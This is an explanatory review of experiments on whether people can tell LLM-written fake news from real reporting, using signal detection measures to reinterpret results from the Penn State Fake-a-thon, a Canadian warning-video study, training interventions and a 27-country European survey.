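# How well people tell LLM-written fake news from real reporting, and what accuracy scores leave out

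## What readers are asked to judge and what an accuracy score records

Fake news is false material made to look like news in order to mislead. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text, have made it easy to produce. Given a short instruction, they can invent a fluent report in the style of a local paper or change the figures in a true one. Psychologists and computer scientists run experiments to test whether ordinary readers can tell such articles from real reporting. The result people usually quote is accuracy, the share of all items that a reader classifies correctly.

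In the simplest version of the experiment, a volunteer reads a short article with no link, byline or publisher's name, then presses a button marked "real" or "fake". Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 papers on how people judge true and false news. Participants rated about 20 items on average, nearly always a mix of true and false. Some researchers offered a plain yes or no, but the most common scale had four points, for instance from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate".

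Readers say they rely on web addresses, company names and authors' names to judge a story, so researchers who care only about the content remove them. Webster, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues (2026), in *The news we use*, reviewed 881 psychological studies of fake news and found that about a third showed plain text, while two-fifths presented the item as a social media post. Removing the publisher may make little difference, since Pfänder and Altay found no statistically significant difference in how well people separated true from false between studies that displayed the source and studies that did not. But they also point out that people may protect themselves mainly by staying with outlets they trust, which a test that uses anonymous texts can't measure. Only 15 of the 881 studies reported using AI-generated fakes, so most of what psychologists know about judging fake news comes from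 fakes that people wrote.

### Veracity and source

With LLMs in the picture, the word "fake" on the button becomes ambiguous. One volunteer takes it to mean "this did not happen", another "no journalist wrote this". The first is making a veracity judgement, an answer to the question "is this true or false?" The second is making a source judgement, an answer to "did a person or a machine write this?" The two questions are independent, and every combination of answers occurs:

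| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by a person** | A reporter's account of a council meeting | A fabricated report that vaccinations cause autism |
| **Written by a machine** | A weather report that an LLM drafted from forecast data | An LLM's account of a factory explosion that never happened |

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) object to the single real/fake button because it treats a machine's paraphrase of a true story as misinformation.

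An accuracy score can reflect how well readers recognise LLM-written text rather than how well they recognise false news. If every fake in an experiment comes from an LLM and every real article comes from a newspaper, a volunteer who always spots LLM-written text and labels it fake, without considering whether it is true, scores 100%. If an LLM instead writes half of the real articles and people write half of the fakes, the same volunteer scores 50%, no better than chance.

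A design of the second sort is closer to what newspaper readers now encounter. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. They ran each through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as mixed, about 9% in all. The rate was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. Much of this is routine copy. At Advance Publications, a chain of regional news sites, the program flagged 81% of weather reports.

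These figures come from a detector, Pangram, and some of the paper's authors work for the company that makes it. In the paper's checks, Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces that three national newspapers published before December 2022, when ChatGPT was new or not yet released. In a test on 1,000 articles, a rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with 98% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78% of its "AI-generated" labels. The paper attributes this gap to differences in how the two programs handle mixed text. The 9% figure is therefore probably about the right size, but the boundary between "mixed" and "AI-generated" is imprecise.

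Machine authorship does hint at falsehood. Russell and colleagues read 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human, looking for claims the writer or the model had made up: invented quotations, wrong statistics, misdated events. They found at least one in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and in 5 of the others. But a reader who dismissed every machine-written article as false would wrongly dismiss the other 59. The errors in the 41 also differ from fake news because they may not have been intentional. Readers could seldom apply such a rule anyway, since only seven in a sample of 200 flagged articles disclosed that AI had been used.

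### The four possible outcomes

If the question is clear and "fake" means false and made to mislead, each answer falls into one of four cells.

| | The article is fake | The article is real |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader answers "fake"** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Reader answers "real"** | Miss | Correct rejection |

Accuracy is the share of all items that the reader labels correctly, counting both hits (fake items called fake) and correct rejections (real items called real). The hit rate is the share of fake items that the reader calls fake, and the false alarm rate is the share of real items that the reader calls fake. The experiment's design, not the reader, sets the base rate, which is the share of fake items among everything shown.

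The hit rate alone doesn't show whether someone can tell fake news from real reporting, because a person who answers "fake" every time has a hit rate of 100%. More than a third of the studies that Webster and colleagues reviewed showed participants only fake items, so their results can't be used to distinguish better judgment from greater suspicion. Researchers testing a training course need to include real articles to learn whether it lowers belief in those as well as in fakes.

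Accuracy counts both kinds of error but adds them together. Suppose two readers each judge 50 fakes and 50 real articles. Reader A calls 40 of the fakes and 30 of the real articles fake. Reader B calls 20 of the fakes and 10 of the real articles fake. A has 40 hits and 20 correct rejections, while B has 20 hits and 40 correct rejections. Both score 60%, even though A doubts most of the real articles and B believes most of the fakes.

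### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two things that an accuracy score combines. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues argue for applying it to news in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*.

Signal detection theory assumes that every article gives the reader some impression of fakeness, weak or strong. Fake articles give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from each kind of article follow a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The reader picks a cut-off and calls everything above it fake. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and it measures how well the reader separates fake from real, apart from any general leaning towards one answer. Response bias, written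 c, measures that leaning by the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves.

Both come from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a bell curve that has that proportion of the area under the curve below it, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the centre. Half the area lies below the centre, so z(0.5) is 0. Similarly, z(0.8) is 0.84, z(0.2) is −0.84, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.4) is −0.25.

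Reader A has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.6, which gives d′ = 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 and c = −½ (0.84 + 0.25), or about −0.55. Reader B has rates of 0.4 and 0.2, which gives d′ = −0.25 + 0.84 = 0.59 and c of about +0.55. Both readers are equally good at telling fake from real, but A leans towards answering "fake", as a negative c indicates, and B leans towards "real", as a positive c indicates. A reader with a c of zero makes both kinds of error equally often. With the same d′ and a c of zero, either reader would have scored about 62%.

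Readers with equal accuracy can have different d′. A third reader who called 49 of the 50 fakes and 39 of the 50 real articles fake would also score 60%, but with a d′ of 1.28, more than twice that of A or B. The d′ is higher because a gap of 20 percentage points, here between 98% and 78%, corresponds to a longer stretch of the bell curve near the ends of the scale. This reader tells fake from real better than A or B but scores no higher because they call nearly everything fake.

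In its usual form, the method assumes that both curves are equally wide. If a reader makes no mistakes, d′ is infinite, and researchers have to adjust the rates. One common fix replaces a perfect hit rate on ten fakes with 0.95. A typical participant, who sees about 20 items, can then reach a d′ of at most about 3.3. Researchers also differ in what they count as a hit. Batailler and colleagues count a real item that the reader calls real as a hit, as does the more recent *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a positive c in these papers means that the reader leans towards "fake".

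Leanings of this kind turn up in real data. Pfänder and Altay pooled studies covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, with false news written overwhelmingly by people. Participants rated true items as more accurate than false ones by a wide margin, 1.12 standard deviations, and were better at rejecting false items than at accepting true ones, by 0.32 standard deviations. The leaning depends on the items, however. In three of the studies, which took fresh headlines straight from news outlets instead of picking fakes that fact-checkers had already debunked, people erred towards belief. The leaning also depends on whose side a story favours. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) treat the readiness to accept whatever agrees with one's own views as a separate factor from sensitivity and the general threshold.

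### The base rate

Experiments that show readers both fake and real articles most often use equal numbers of each; Webster and colleagues counted 315 studies with an equal mix. A and B get similar scores under that mix, but their scores differ outside the laboratory, where the mix is different.

Suppose both readers keep their hit and false alarm rates, but 10 of 1,000 articles are fake and 990 are real. Reader A catches 8 fakes but calls 594 real articles fake. A's accuracy falls to about 40%, and only about 1.3% of the 602 articles A flags are fake. Reader B catches 4 fakes, flags 198 real articles, and scores about 80%. Someone who answered "real" every time would score 99%.

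| Base rate | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Accuracy of always answering "real" | Fakes among what A flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 57% |
| 25% | 50% | 70% | 75% | 31% |
| 5% | 42% | 78% | 95% | 6.6% |
| 1% | 40% | 80% | 99% | 1.3% |

Which row is realistic depends on where people read and on what counts as false. *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022) estimates that misinformation makes up about 5% of the news that people in the United States and Europe consume online, and cites an estimate of 0.15% for the whole American media diet. Those figures count everything from outlets known for unreliable stories, whether or not the particular story was false. Fact-checkers working with Science Feedback judged individual posts in four EU countries in October 2025, and found false or misleading information in about 25% of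 those on TikTok and 1% of those on LinkedIn (*What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*). They sampled only posts on topics of public interest, weighted by how many people saw them. The choice of topics matters because the search keywords used to collect posts affect such estimates more than disagreements among the people who label them do, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026). All these measures also include misleading material that isn't fake news.

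Holding the readers' rates fixed is also a simplification. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* cites an experiment by Orchinik and colleagues in which people who saw mostly true items became more likely to call false ones true, and people who saw mostly false items became more likely to call true ones false. In a feed with one fake in a hundred, Reader A would probably start to judge items somewhat more like Reader B. Sensitivity seems steadier. According to Webster and colleagues, Altay's group varied the share of fake headlines from 17% to 83% and found no change in people's ability to tell them from real ones. This is a reason to prefer d′ when comparing experiments with different mixes of real and fake items.

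When few articles are fake, nearly all the possible gains in accuracy come from judging real articles better. If 5% of articles are fake, A misses 10 fakes in every 1,000 articles. Lowering A's false alarm rate by about one percentage point would correct as many judgements as catching all 10. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier use similar arithmetic to argue that more effort should go into helping people trust reliable news. Their model, like an accuracy score, gives every item the same weight, and they acknowledge that it leaves out the possibility that a single falsehood could do exceptional damage.

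### What the score omits

Readers' response bias can be calculated if researchers publish hit and false alarm rates along with accuracy. Information about readers' confidence is lost unless researchers ask for it. A lucky guess and a confident correct answer count the same toward accuracy, so the score doesn't measure calibration (how well readers' confidence matches how often they are right) or resolution (whether they are more confident in the answers they get right).

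An accuracy score also doesn't measure what people do with a story. Asking readers to judge a story prompts them to think about accuracy, which they may not do while scrolling, and someone can share a story without believing it or believe it without sharing it. The score also counts every fake the same, whether an LLM invented the whole event or changed one number in a true report. Readers' estimates of how much of the true article was changed (the altered share) and of how much of the text a machine wrote are separate measurements.

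Finally, an accuracy score doesn't record why readers answered as they did. They may suspect a harmful purpose behind an article, which researchers record as perceived intent, or they may dislike the style. A volunteer who presses "fake" because of a clumsy sentence gets the same point as one who knows that the hospital in the story does not exist.

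## Penn State's detection contest and a Canadian test of warning videos

On 1 April 2024, Pennsylvania State University's Center for Socially Responsible AI opened the *Fake-a-thon*, a contest in creating and detecting LLM-written fake news. In the first phase, 110 people from the university used LLMs such as ChatGPT to produce 252 fake news stories. In the second, 84 others, nearly all of them students, tried to tell those stories from real ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed both phases in *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* and gave an LLM the same detection task.

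Each reader judged 18 stories without using the internet. Nine came at random from the 252 fakes and nine from 35 real stories. The organisers took the real stories from outlets such as *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and CNN, and picked unusual ones so that readers wouldn't already know them. Readers also had to explain in writing why each fake was false. The four with the most correct answers won $50 each.

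Three readers judged each fake, but there were only 35 real stories, so about 22 readers judged each of those. A few especially odd real stories could therefore have lowered the group's score. The paper's statistical tests allow for chance differences between readers but not between stories.

Wang and colleagues then gave the same stories to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. They tested it on batches of 18, in the order a human reader had seen them, and on one story at a time. Its overall accuracy was similar either way, though it recognised slightly more of the real stories when given them one at a time.

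### The same hit rate with different false alarm rates

Human readers and GPT-4o each caught about 60% of the fake stories. Readers wrongly called about 47% of the real stories fake, compared with about 11% for GPT-4o, so the gap in accuracy between them came entirely from the real stories.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 60% | 47% | 57% | 0.33 | −0.09 |
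| GPT-4o | 60% | 11% | 75% | 1.5 | +0.49 |

The false alarm rates were calculated from the paper's statistical tables, and the last two columns apply the formulas for sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) to group averages instead of to each reader, so all of these figures are approximate. Wang and colleagues treat "real" as the positive answer, so their "false negatives" are false alarms here and their "false positives" are misses.

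In their summary, they describe LLMs as about 68% more effective than people at detecting real news. This is a relative difference. GPT-4o recognised about 89% of the real stories and people about 53%, so its rate was about 1.68 times theirs, or 36 percentage points higher.

Wang and colleagues describe people and LLMs as performing comparably on fakes, which is true of the hit rates. But GPT-4o caught 60% of the fakes while seldom doubting real stories, whereas people had a similar hit rate but doubted nearly half of the real stories. With the same d′ and the human readers' readiness to answer "fake", GPT-4o would have caught about 80% of the fakes and wrongly doubted about 26% of the real stories.

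The human hit rate also depends on how researchers combine answers. In their breakdown by topic, Wang and colleagues count the majority verdict of the three people who judged each fake. By that method, people caught about 66% of the fakes that had no picture. Three independent readers who each catch 60% of fakes would catch about 65% by majority vote, so pooling alone accounts for nearly all of the increase.

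Pictures are a weak point in the design. All 35 real stories came with one, but only 63 of the 252 fakes did. Someone who answered "real" for every story with a picture and "fake" for the rest would have got every real story right and caught 75% of the fakes, for an accuracy of about 88%. The human readers plainly didn't work this out. GPT-4o saw the pictures too, at least in the batches, and they may have helped it recognise the real stories.

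### Whether the warning made readers doubt real news

Wang and colleagues think readers mistook real stories for fake ones because the contest had told them that some were fake, which made them suspicious. This explanation is plausible, but the contest couldn't test it because every reader got the warning. Measuring the warning's effect would require a second group who read the same stories without being told that any were fake.

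The readers' leaning towards "fake" was also small. They called roughly 9.6 of their 18 stories fake, when 9 were. They did somewhat worse on real stories than on fakes, but the difference had a p-value of 0.09 after correction for multiple comparisons, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. With the same d′ and no leaning, readers would have recognised about 57% of the real stories instead of 53%. That would close 4 of the 36 points between them and GPT-4o. Most of the readers' false alarms came from low sensitivity, which a warning may or may not affect.

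Other features of the contest could also have produced the small leaning towards "fake". The real stories were deliberately odd, and odd stories look more like inventions. Penn State's announcement also promised prizes to those "who correctly identify the most stories as fake", although the recruitment message offered them for judging the most news correctly. A reader who remembered the announcement had a reason to press "fake" when in doubt. GPT-4o leaned towards "real", even though it was instructed to act as an expert in fake news detection and decide whether each article was fake or real.

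Wang and colleagues suggest that alertness may be worthwhile when fake news is common, but warn that too much could make people dismiss legitimate news and retreat to private messaging apps, where misinformation is harder to police. The Penn State contest's results support the concern about dismissing legitimate news more than the benefit of alertness. If 50 of 1,000 articles were fake and readers judged them as the contest's participants did, they would catch 30 fakes and doubt about 450 real articles.

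### What GPT-4o may have known already

The readers had no internet access, but GPT-4o had been trained on a large share of the internet. Wang and colleagues attribute its success on real stories to its training on online news. If the training data included an article about one of the 35 events, GPT-4o could have recognised the event without evaluating the story. A person who had read that morning's *New York Times* would have had the same advantage, which the organisers tried to prevent by choosing unusual stories.

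The results by topic fit this explanation. GPT-4o did worst on fakes about local and community news, catching 7 of 24, while the majority vote of the human readers caught 16. The authors think that GPT-4o's training data included little about local events, while Penn State students know what happens around the university.

Later work has measured this kind of memory directly. In the experiments behind *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a model given no evidence still judged 75.3% of claims correctly, and the researchers found that it had stored knowledge of outcomes from training. Some of that 75.3% may come from clues in the claims' wording. *LiveFact* (2026), a test set for fake news detectors, sorts evidence by date so that researchers can control how much a model sees. But sorting evidence can't remove what the model learned in training, so a fair contest with human readers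 would need real stories that are newer than the model.

GPT-4o is also an old model. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, tested it again alongside newer models on 6,798 LLM-written fake articles. GPT-4o caught 1% to 29% of them, depending on the kind of article. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, both about a year old now, caught 41% to 95%, and did best when the central claim was entirely false.

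The newer models caught many more of the fakes, but the test set contained no real articles, so they may be better at separating fake from real, more likely to label any article fake, or both. The test had no human readers, so it can't update the Penn State comparison. GPT-4o's hit rate fell from 60% in the contest to below 30% on these articles, which shows how much the rate depends on the fakes and the instructions.

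### Warning videos in Canada

The experiment in *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) did include people who got no warning. In November 2023, the researchers recruited 897 Canadian adults through an online panel, matched to the population by age, gender and education, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a video about political disinformation, one watched a video about art, and a control group watched nothing.

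Both videos lasted about two minutes and used screen recordings of ChatGPT, which writes text, and Midjourney, which makes images, narrated in a calm, neutral voice. The disinformation video showed someone using the tools to make a false article and a lifelike picture of Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes, but left out steps so that viewers couldn't copy the process. The art video showed the same tools producing a poem about a car made of potatoes, with a matching image. The researchers included it to separate the effect of learning what the tools can do from the effect of a warning about their misuse. Neither video gave advice on spotting fakes.

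When asked for their reactions, most people who saw the disinformation video said it scared them and that they no longer knew "what to believe". Most who saw the art video were untroubled, though a few also found it frightening.

Everyone then saw eight news items, each a headline with a picture. Four were genuine, and the researchers had made the other four with AI tools. For each item, participants answered "Did the depicted event ever occur?", so they were judging whether the event was real rather than whether AI had made the item.

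Participants in all three groups were close to guessing. Their average d′ was 0.15 and average c was −0.16, a slight leaning towards answering "fake". After a trial run, the researchers had left out items that nearly everyone got right or wrong, which probably kept d′ low.

| Group | d′ (95% interval) | c (95% interval) | Implied hit rate | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No video | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) | −0.07 (−0.18 to 0.03) | 55% | 50% |
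| Art video | about 0.2 (0.03 to 0.38) | −0.19 (−0.31 to −0.08) | 61% | 54% |
| Disinformation video | 0.14 (−0.01 to 0.30) | −0.22 (−0.33 to −0.11) | 61% | 56% |

The implied rates are for a hypothetical reader whose d′ and c equal the group's averages. The paper lists a d′ of 0.52 for the art group, which lies outside the interval reported for it and is probably a misprint. A value near 0.2 fits both the interval and the average for the whole sample.

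The disinformation video raised viewers' odds of calling an item fake by 16% compared with the control group, but it didn't raise d′. Someone who would otherwise call half of the items fake would call about 54% of them fake after watching it. The increase was about the same for genuine news as for false news. The art group fell in between and didn't differ significantly from either of the other groups, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warning about misuse mattered or whether a demonstration of the tools was enough.

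The evidence for this shift is weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. Tulin and colleagues found no significant difference in c across the three groups (p = 0.12). The significant result comes from a separate analysis of some 7,000 individual answers, which treats each person's eight answers as if they came from eight different people and so makes small differences look more certain than they are. Tulin and colleagues also say that people who saw no video already leaned towards "fake", but the interval for that group's c includes zero.

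The experiment also does not rule out a small gain in sensitivity. Each participant judged only four fakes and four genuine items, so any one person's d′ is very imprecise. The groups' intervals are wide enough to allow an undetected increase in d′ of about 0.2 from the disinformation video, or roughly four percentage points of accuracy.

The Canadian results make Wang and colleagues' account of forewarning a little more credible, since a warning seems to have moved c in the direction they describe and by a similarly small amount. But the Canadian control group wasn't free of suspicion either. Tulin and colleagues start from truth-default theory, which holds that people accept what they read until something makes them suspicious, and they note that asking someone to judge a statement's accuracy may be enough. People previously unfamiliar with generative AI had 33% higher odds of calling an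 item fake, a bigger difference than the video made.

### Why a score on fakes alone would have looked like success

The implied hit rate on the four fakes rises from 55% without a video to 61% after the disinformation video. If the researchers had shown participants only those fakes, as psychologists often do, journalists could have reported that two minutes of teaching makes people better at spotting AI-generated fake news.

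But the implied false alarm rate on genuine items also rises, from 50% to 56%, so accuracy rises only from 52.4% to 52.7%. The video made viewers more likely to say that an event had not happened, whether or not it had. Outside the laboratory, where most news is true, this would cause more errors than it prevented.

Tulin and colleagues still see reasons to teach people about generative AI. Corrections published after a false story has spread don't fully undo its effect, so it helps to reach people first. They argue that scepticism can be useful in a crisis, when false reports are more common, and that it may lead people to verify stories or read fact-checks, though they didn't measure whether their viewers did either. They advise against continuing to rely on warnings that mainly frighten people. Instead, they recommend lessons that give concrete guidance on recognising AI-generated content,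 where possible, direct people to reliable sources and remind them that there are plenty.

### Training that did raise sensitivity

Concrete guidance has worked for images. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), intelligence analysts sorted real images from AI-made ones before and after 30 minutes of training. Their accuracy rose by about 9 percentage points from 72%, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 15.4 points. Accuracy on the real images rose by 14 points, so the analysts had not simply become more suspicious, though the interval for that gain is wide, from under 1 point to nearly 28.

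However, the analysts were judging the source, and a real photograph can accompany a false story. An earlier attempt to teach people to judge the source of text achieved much less. According to *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), Clark and colleagues found that untrained people identified text from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, no better than chance, and that guidelines and worked examples raised their accuracy only to 55%.

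Researchers disagree about whether inoculation, the best-known method, helps people judge what is true. It gives people a warning and a weak dose of a manipulation technique, in the hope that they will recognise it later. The online game *Bad News* is one popular version. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* tested how well players told true from fake Indian headlines. In the condition that matched the original experiment, players did not get significantly better at telling them apart, but they became more likely to call headlines false.

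However, Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a signal detection re-analysis of 33 inoculation studies, with more than 37,000 participants, that found better discernment and no added response bias. Stafford presents it as a rebuttal of an earlier re-analysis of eight studies. The larger number of studies is a good reason to give it more weight, but its average can hide individual games or lessons that only make people more suspicious.

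Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues (2026), in *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment*, left advice out of their training. They reasoned that tips go out of date as false news changes, and that many supposed warning signs, such as emotional language, are also common in true news. Their trainees learned from examples instead, as people learn to tell one family of birds from another. Trainees first looked at 32 headlines labelled "true" or "false". They then sorted 32 new ones, finding out after each answer whether they were right. Finally, they rated about 30 more headlines without feedback.

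The researchers measured sensitivity by the AUC, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen true headline as more believable than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the first experiment, with 214 American adults, the AUC was 0.75 for trainees and 0.70 for people without training. If the believability of true and false headlines follows bell curves of equal width, that is a rise in d′ of about 0.2, a gain the Canadian experiment could have missed. The result was significant (p = 0.035), but in a Bayesian analysis the data were only 1.2 times as likely if the training worked as if it didn't. The researchers also tested the two groups a day apart instead of assigning people at random.

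Trainees leaned further towards "false" than the others did. Their ratings of false headlines fell, but their ratings of true ones barely changed, whereas viewers of the Canadian disinformation video became noticeably more doubtful of true headlines.

In the second experiment, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues randomly assigned 483 people to training or to a control group that played Pac-Man for 15 minutes, so that both groups spent the same time before the test. They also gave trainees badges based on their scores. Trainees scored 0.76 against the control group's 0.73, a smaller gain than before and no longer significant on this measure (p = 0.098), although a separate analysis of the ratings still found an improvement. The training headlines got harder during the session, and the researchers suspected that the badges discouraged trainees by showing them that they were getting worse. In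 the third experiment, with 438 people, they put the hard headlines first. Sensitivity again rose significantly, and this time a Bayesian analysis strongly supported the result.

These experiments used headlines from existing research collections, so they don't show whether the same practice would help with LLM-written articles. The benefit also may not last. When the researchers retested participants from the second experiment 31 days later, the trainees were no better than the Pac-Man players at telling true headlines from false ones.

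## A survey in 27 European countries: believing and sharing false headlines

Readers in the Penn State contest could only call each story real or fake. In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) let people answer on a scale, then asked whether they would share the story.

Between 5 May and 13 June 2025, the researchers surveyed 27,227 members of online panels, about 1,000 in each of 27 European countries. They had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Each person read eight short news items about the Russo-Ukrainian war: two real and human-made, two real and AI-made, two false and human-made, and two false and AI-made. Nobody saw both the human and the AI version of the same story.

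The real stories came from established news outlets. For the false ones, the researchers adapted items from known misinformation sources or built them on recurring false narratives. They then gave GPT-4o each headline and asked for a short news item with a similar title, more detail and a matching picture. The central falsehoods therefore came from people, not GPT-4o. Local experts translated everything from English, which may have removed some differences in style. The paper reports 24 items in the final pool, but it describes eight real and eight false stories in two versions each, which would make 32.

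After each item, people rated how real it seemed on a four-point scale, from "Does not seem real at all" to "It seems completely real". They then rated how likely they were to share it on social media, from "definitely would not" to "definitely would". Unlike the Penn State readers, who were warned beforehand, they learned only at the end that some items were false and some were AI-made.

### Belief by degrees

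Real items scored 2.60 on average and false ones 2.15. Respondents rated 57% of the real items "mostly" or "completely" real, and 34% of the false ones. If those two answers count as "real" and the rest as "fake", respondents identified 66% of the false items as fake (the hit rate) and mistook 43% of the real ones for fake (the false alarm rate). With equal numbers of real and false items, accuracy is about 62%. The d′ is about 0.6 and c is about −0.1, a slight leaning towards "fake".

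The average real item scored barely above 2.5, the midpoint of the scale. Many people must have chosen the middle options, because the reported effects imply that ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, and it would have been 1.5 if half the answers had been at each end of the scale. The 62% accuracy doesn't show this, since people who were sure of themselves and often wrong could have reached the same figure. But the ratings aren't statements of confidence, because "mostly real" can mean either "probably true" or "true apart from some details".

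| Item | Mean belief (1 to 4) | Mean willingness to share (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Real, AI-made | 2.63 | 1.94 |
| Real, human-made | about 2.57 | about 1.93 |
| False, AI-made | about 2.18 | about 1.78 |
| False, human-made | 2.12 | 1.75 |

The approximate figures are calculated from the overall averages that Stefkovics and Gere report. Respondents rated 47% of the AI-made items mostly or completely real, against 44% of the human-made ones, although the researchers had predicted that people would believe AI-made news less. This small difference was about the same for real and false items, so GPT-4o's versions made readers no worse at telling true from false. The gap between ratings of real and false items was about 0.45 points for both AI-made and human-made news. The AI-made items also had AI-made pictures, so the experiment can't show whether the text or the pictures caused the difference.

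### Which readers separated real from false better

The gap between ratings of real and false items was wider among men, older people, people with more education and people who did well on the cognitive reflection test, which consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle, a farmer has 15 sheep and all but 8 die, and many people say that 7 are left instead of 8.

More educated respondents rated real items higher and false items lower than less educated ones did, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Political ideology, financial situation and town size made little difference to the gap between ratings of real and false items. None of the groups distinguished much between AI-made and human-made items.

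Belief in the false items also differed little with distance from the war. In countries bordering Russia or Ukraine, it averaged 2.08 for human-made items and 2.13 for AI-made ones, against 2.14 and 2.19 elsewhere. The gap between real and false items varied among the 27 countries, but with no clear regional pattern. Stefkovics and Gere suggest that their plain format removed the outlets, language cues and political signals that make countries differ in everyday life.

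### Sharing as a separate outcome

Respondents were willing to share 34% of the real items and 26% of the false ones. Average willingness to share was 0.18 points lower for false items than for real ones, while average belief was 0.45 points lower. If people saw equal numbers of real and false items and shared as they said they would, about 43% of the items they shared would be false.

Older respondents were better than younger ones at telling real headlines from false ones, but the researchers found no such age pattern in sharing. Willingness to share was low for every kind of item, which left little room for differences to appear.

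Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) also found different effects on belief and sharing in an experiment with 1,200 people, reported in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. They showed people posts from two American disinformation campaigns, either copied exactly or reworded by an OpenAI model. Neither kind significantly changed belief overall, compared with a control group. But people who saw exact copies became less willing to share them, while people who saw reworded posts did not. The difference between copies and rewordings was not significant (p = 0.075), so the advantage of rewording is uncertain.

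### Whether the model invents the falsehood or retells it

Researchers began comparing AI-written with human-written news when the models were much weaker. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That’s Fit to Fabricate*, ran three experiments with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Readers mostly could not tell its stories from human-written ones. Partisanship affected how credible they found a story, but reading the stories did little to change their views on foreign policy. Readers found the AI-written news at least as credible as the human-written news, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

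Later studies disagree about whether people believe human-written or LLM-written falsehoods more. *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023) used 220 tweets on 11 subjects, including vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. People wrote half of them and GPT-3 wrote the other half, and half of each set were true. The researchers kept only tweets that two of them independently judged clearly true or clearly false. The 697 participants, recruited through Facebook advertisements, marked each tweet they saw as accurate or misinformation, and rated their confidence before and after.

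Participants judged 11% of GPT-3's false tweets accurate, compared with 8% of those written by people. They also judged more of GPT-3's true tweets accurate, 84% compared with 72%. These averages imply a d′, a measure of how well people distinguish true from false, of about 2.2 for GPT-3's tweets and 2.0 for the human ones. They also imply that participants were less inclined to call GPT-3's tweets "misinformation". As in the European survey, people were more likely to believe the model's text, whether it was true or false. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, cautions against concluding from these short texts that AI is more persuasive in general.

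Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024), in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, found the opposite for belief. They showed 988 American adults 20 false statements about COVID-19, ten written by people and ten by GPT-4. Participants rated 36.3% of GPT-4's statements accurate, compared with 49.6% of the human-written ones. But they were willing to share 11.9% of GPT-4's statements and 11.6% of the human-written ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.69). The correlation between believing a statement and being willing to share it was only 0.16, though such correlations tend to be low when few people are willing to share.

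The researchers also report that 98.9% of participants fell for at least one of GPT-4's ten statements. That is the share to expect if everyone had a 36.3% chance of being wrong about each. Since all 20 statements were false, the experiment can't separate good judgement from general doubt. For instance, women rated the statements as less accurate than men did, but in the European survey women distinguished less than men between real and false items.

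Bashardoust and colleagues think their results differ from Spitale's because of the type of text. People's tweets may contain grammatical errors that give readers a reason for doubt, while news usually has none, whoever writes it. This could explain why Spitale's participants doubted the human tweets more, including the true ones. It doesn't explain why Bashardoust's participants believed GPT-4's statements less than the human ones, and a one-sentence claim leaves little room for style.

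A more likely reason is that the claims came from different sources. Bashardoust and colleagues took their human-made statements from fact-checking sites and an earlier study. Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that have already spread, and claims that spread have usually convinced somebody. GPT-4 wrote new statements in response to the prompt "Write an incorrect statement about COVID-19", which didn't ask for anything convincing. One was that the virus spreads only in cold weather or places with low humidity.

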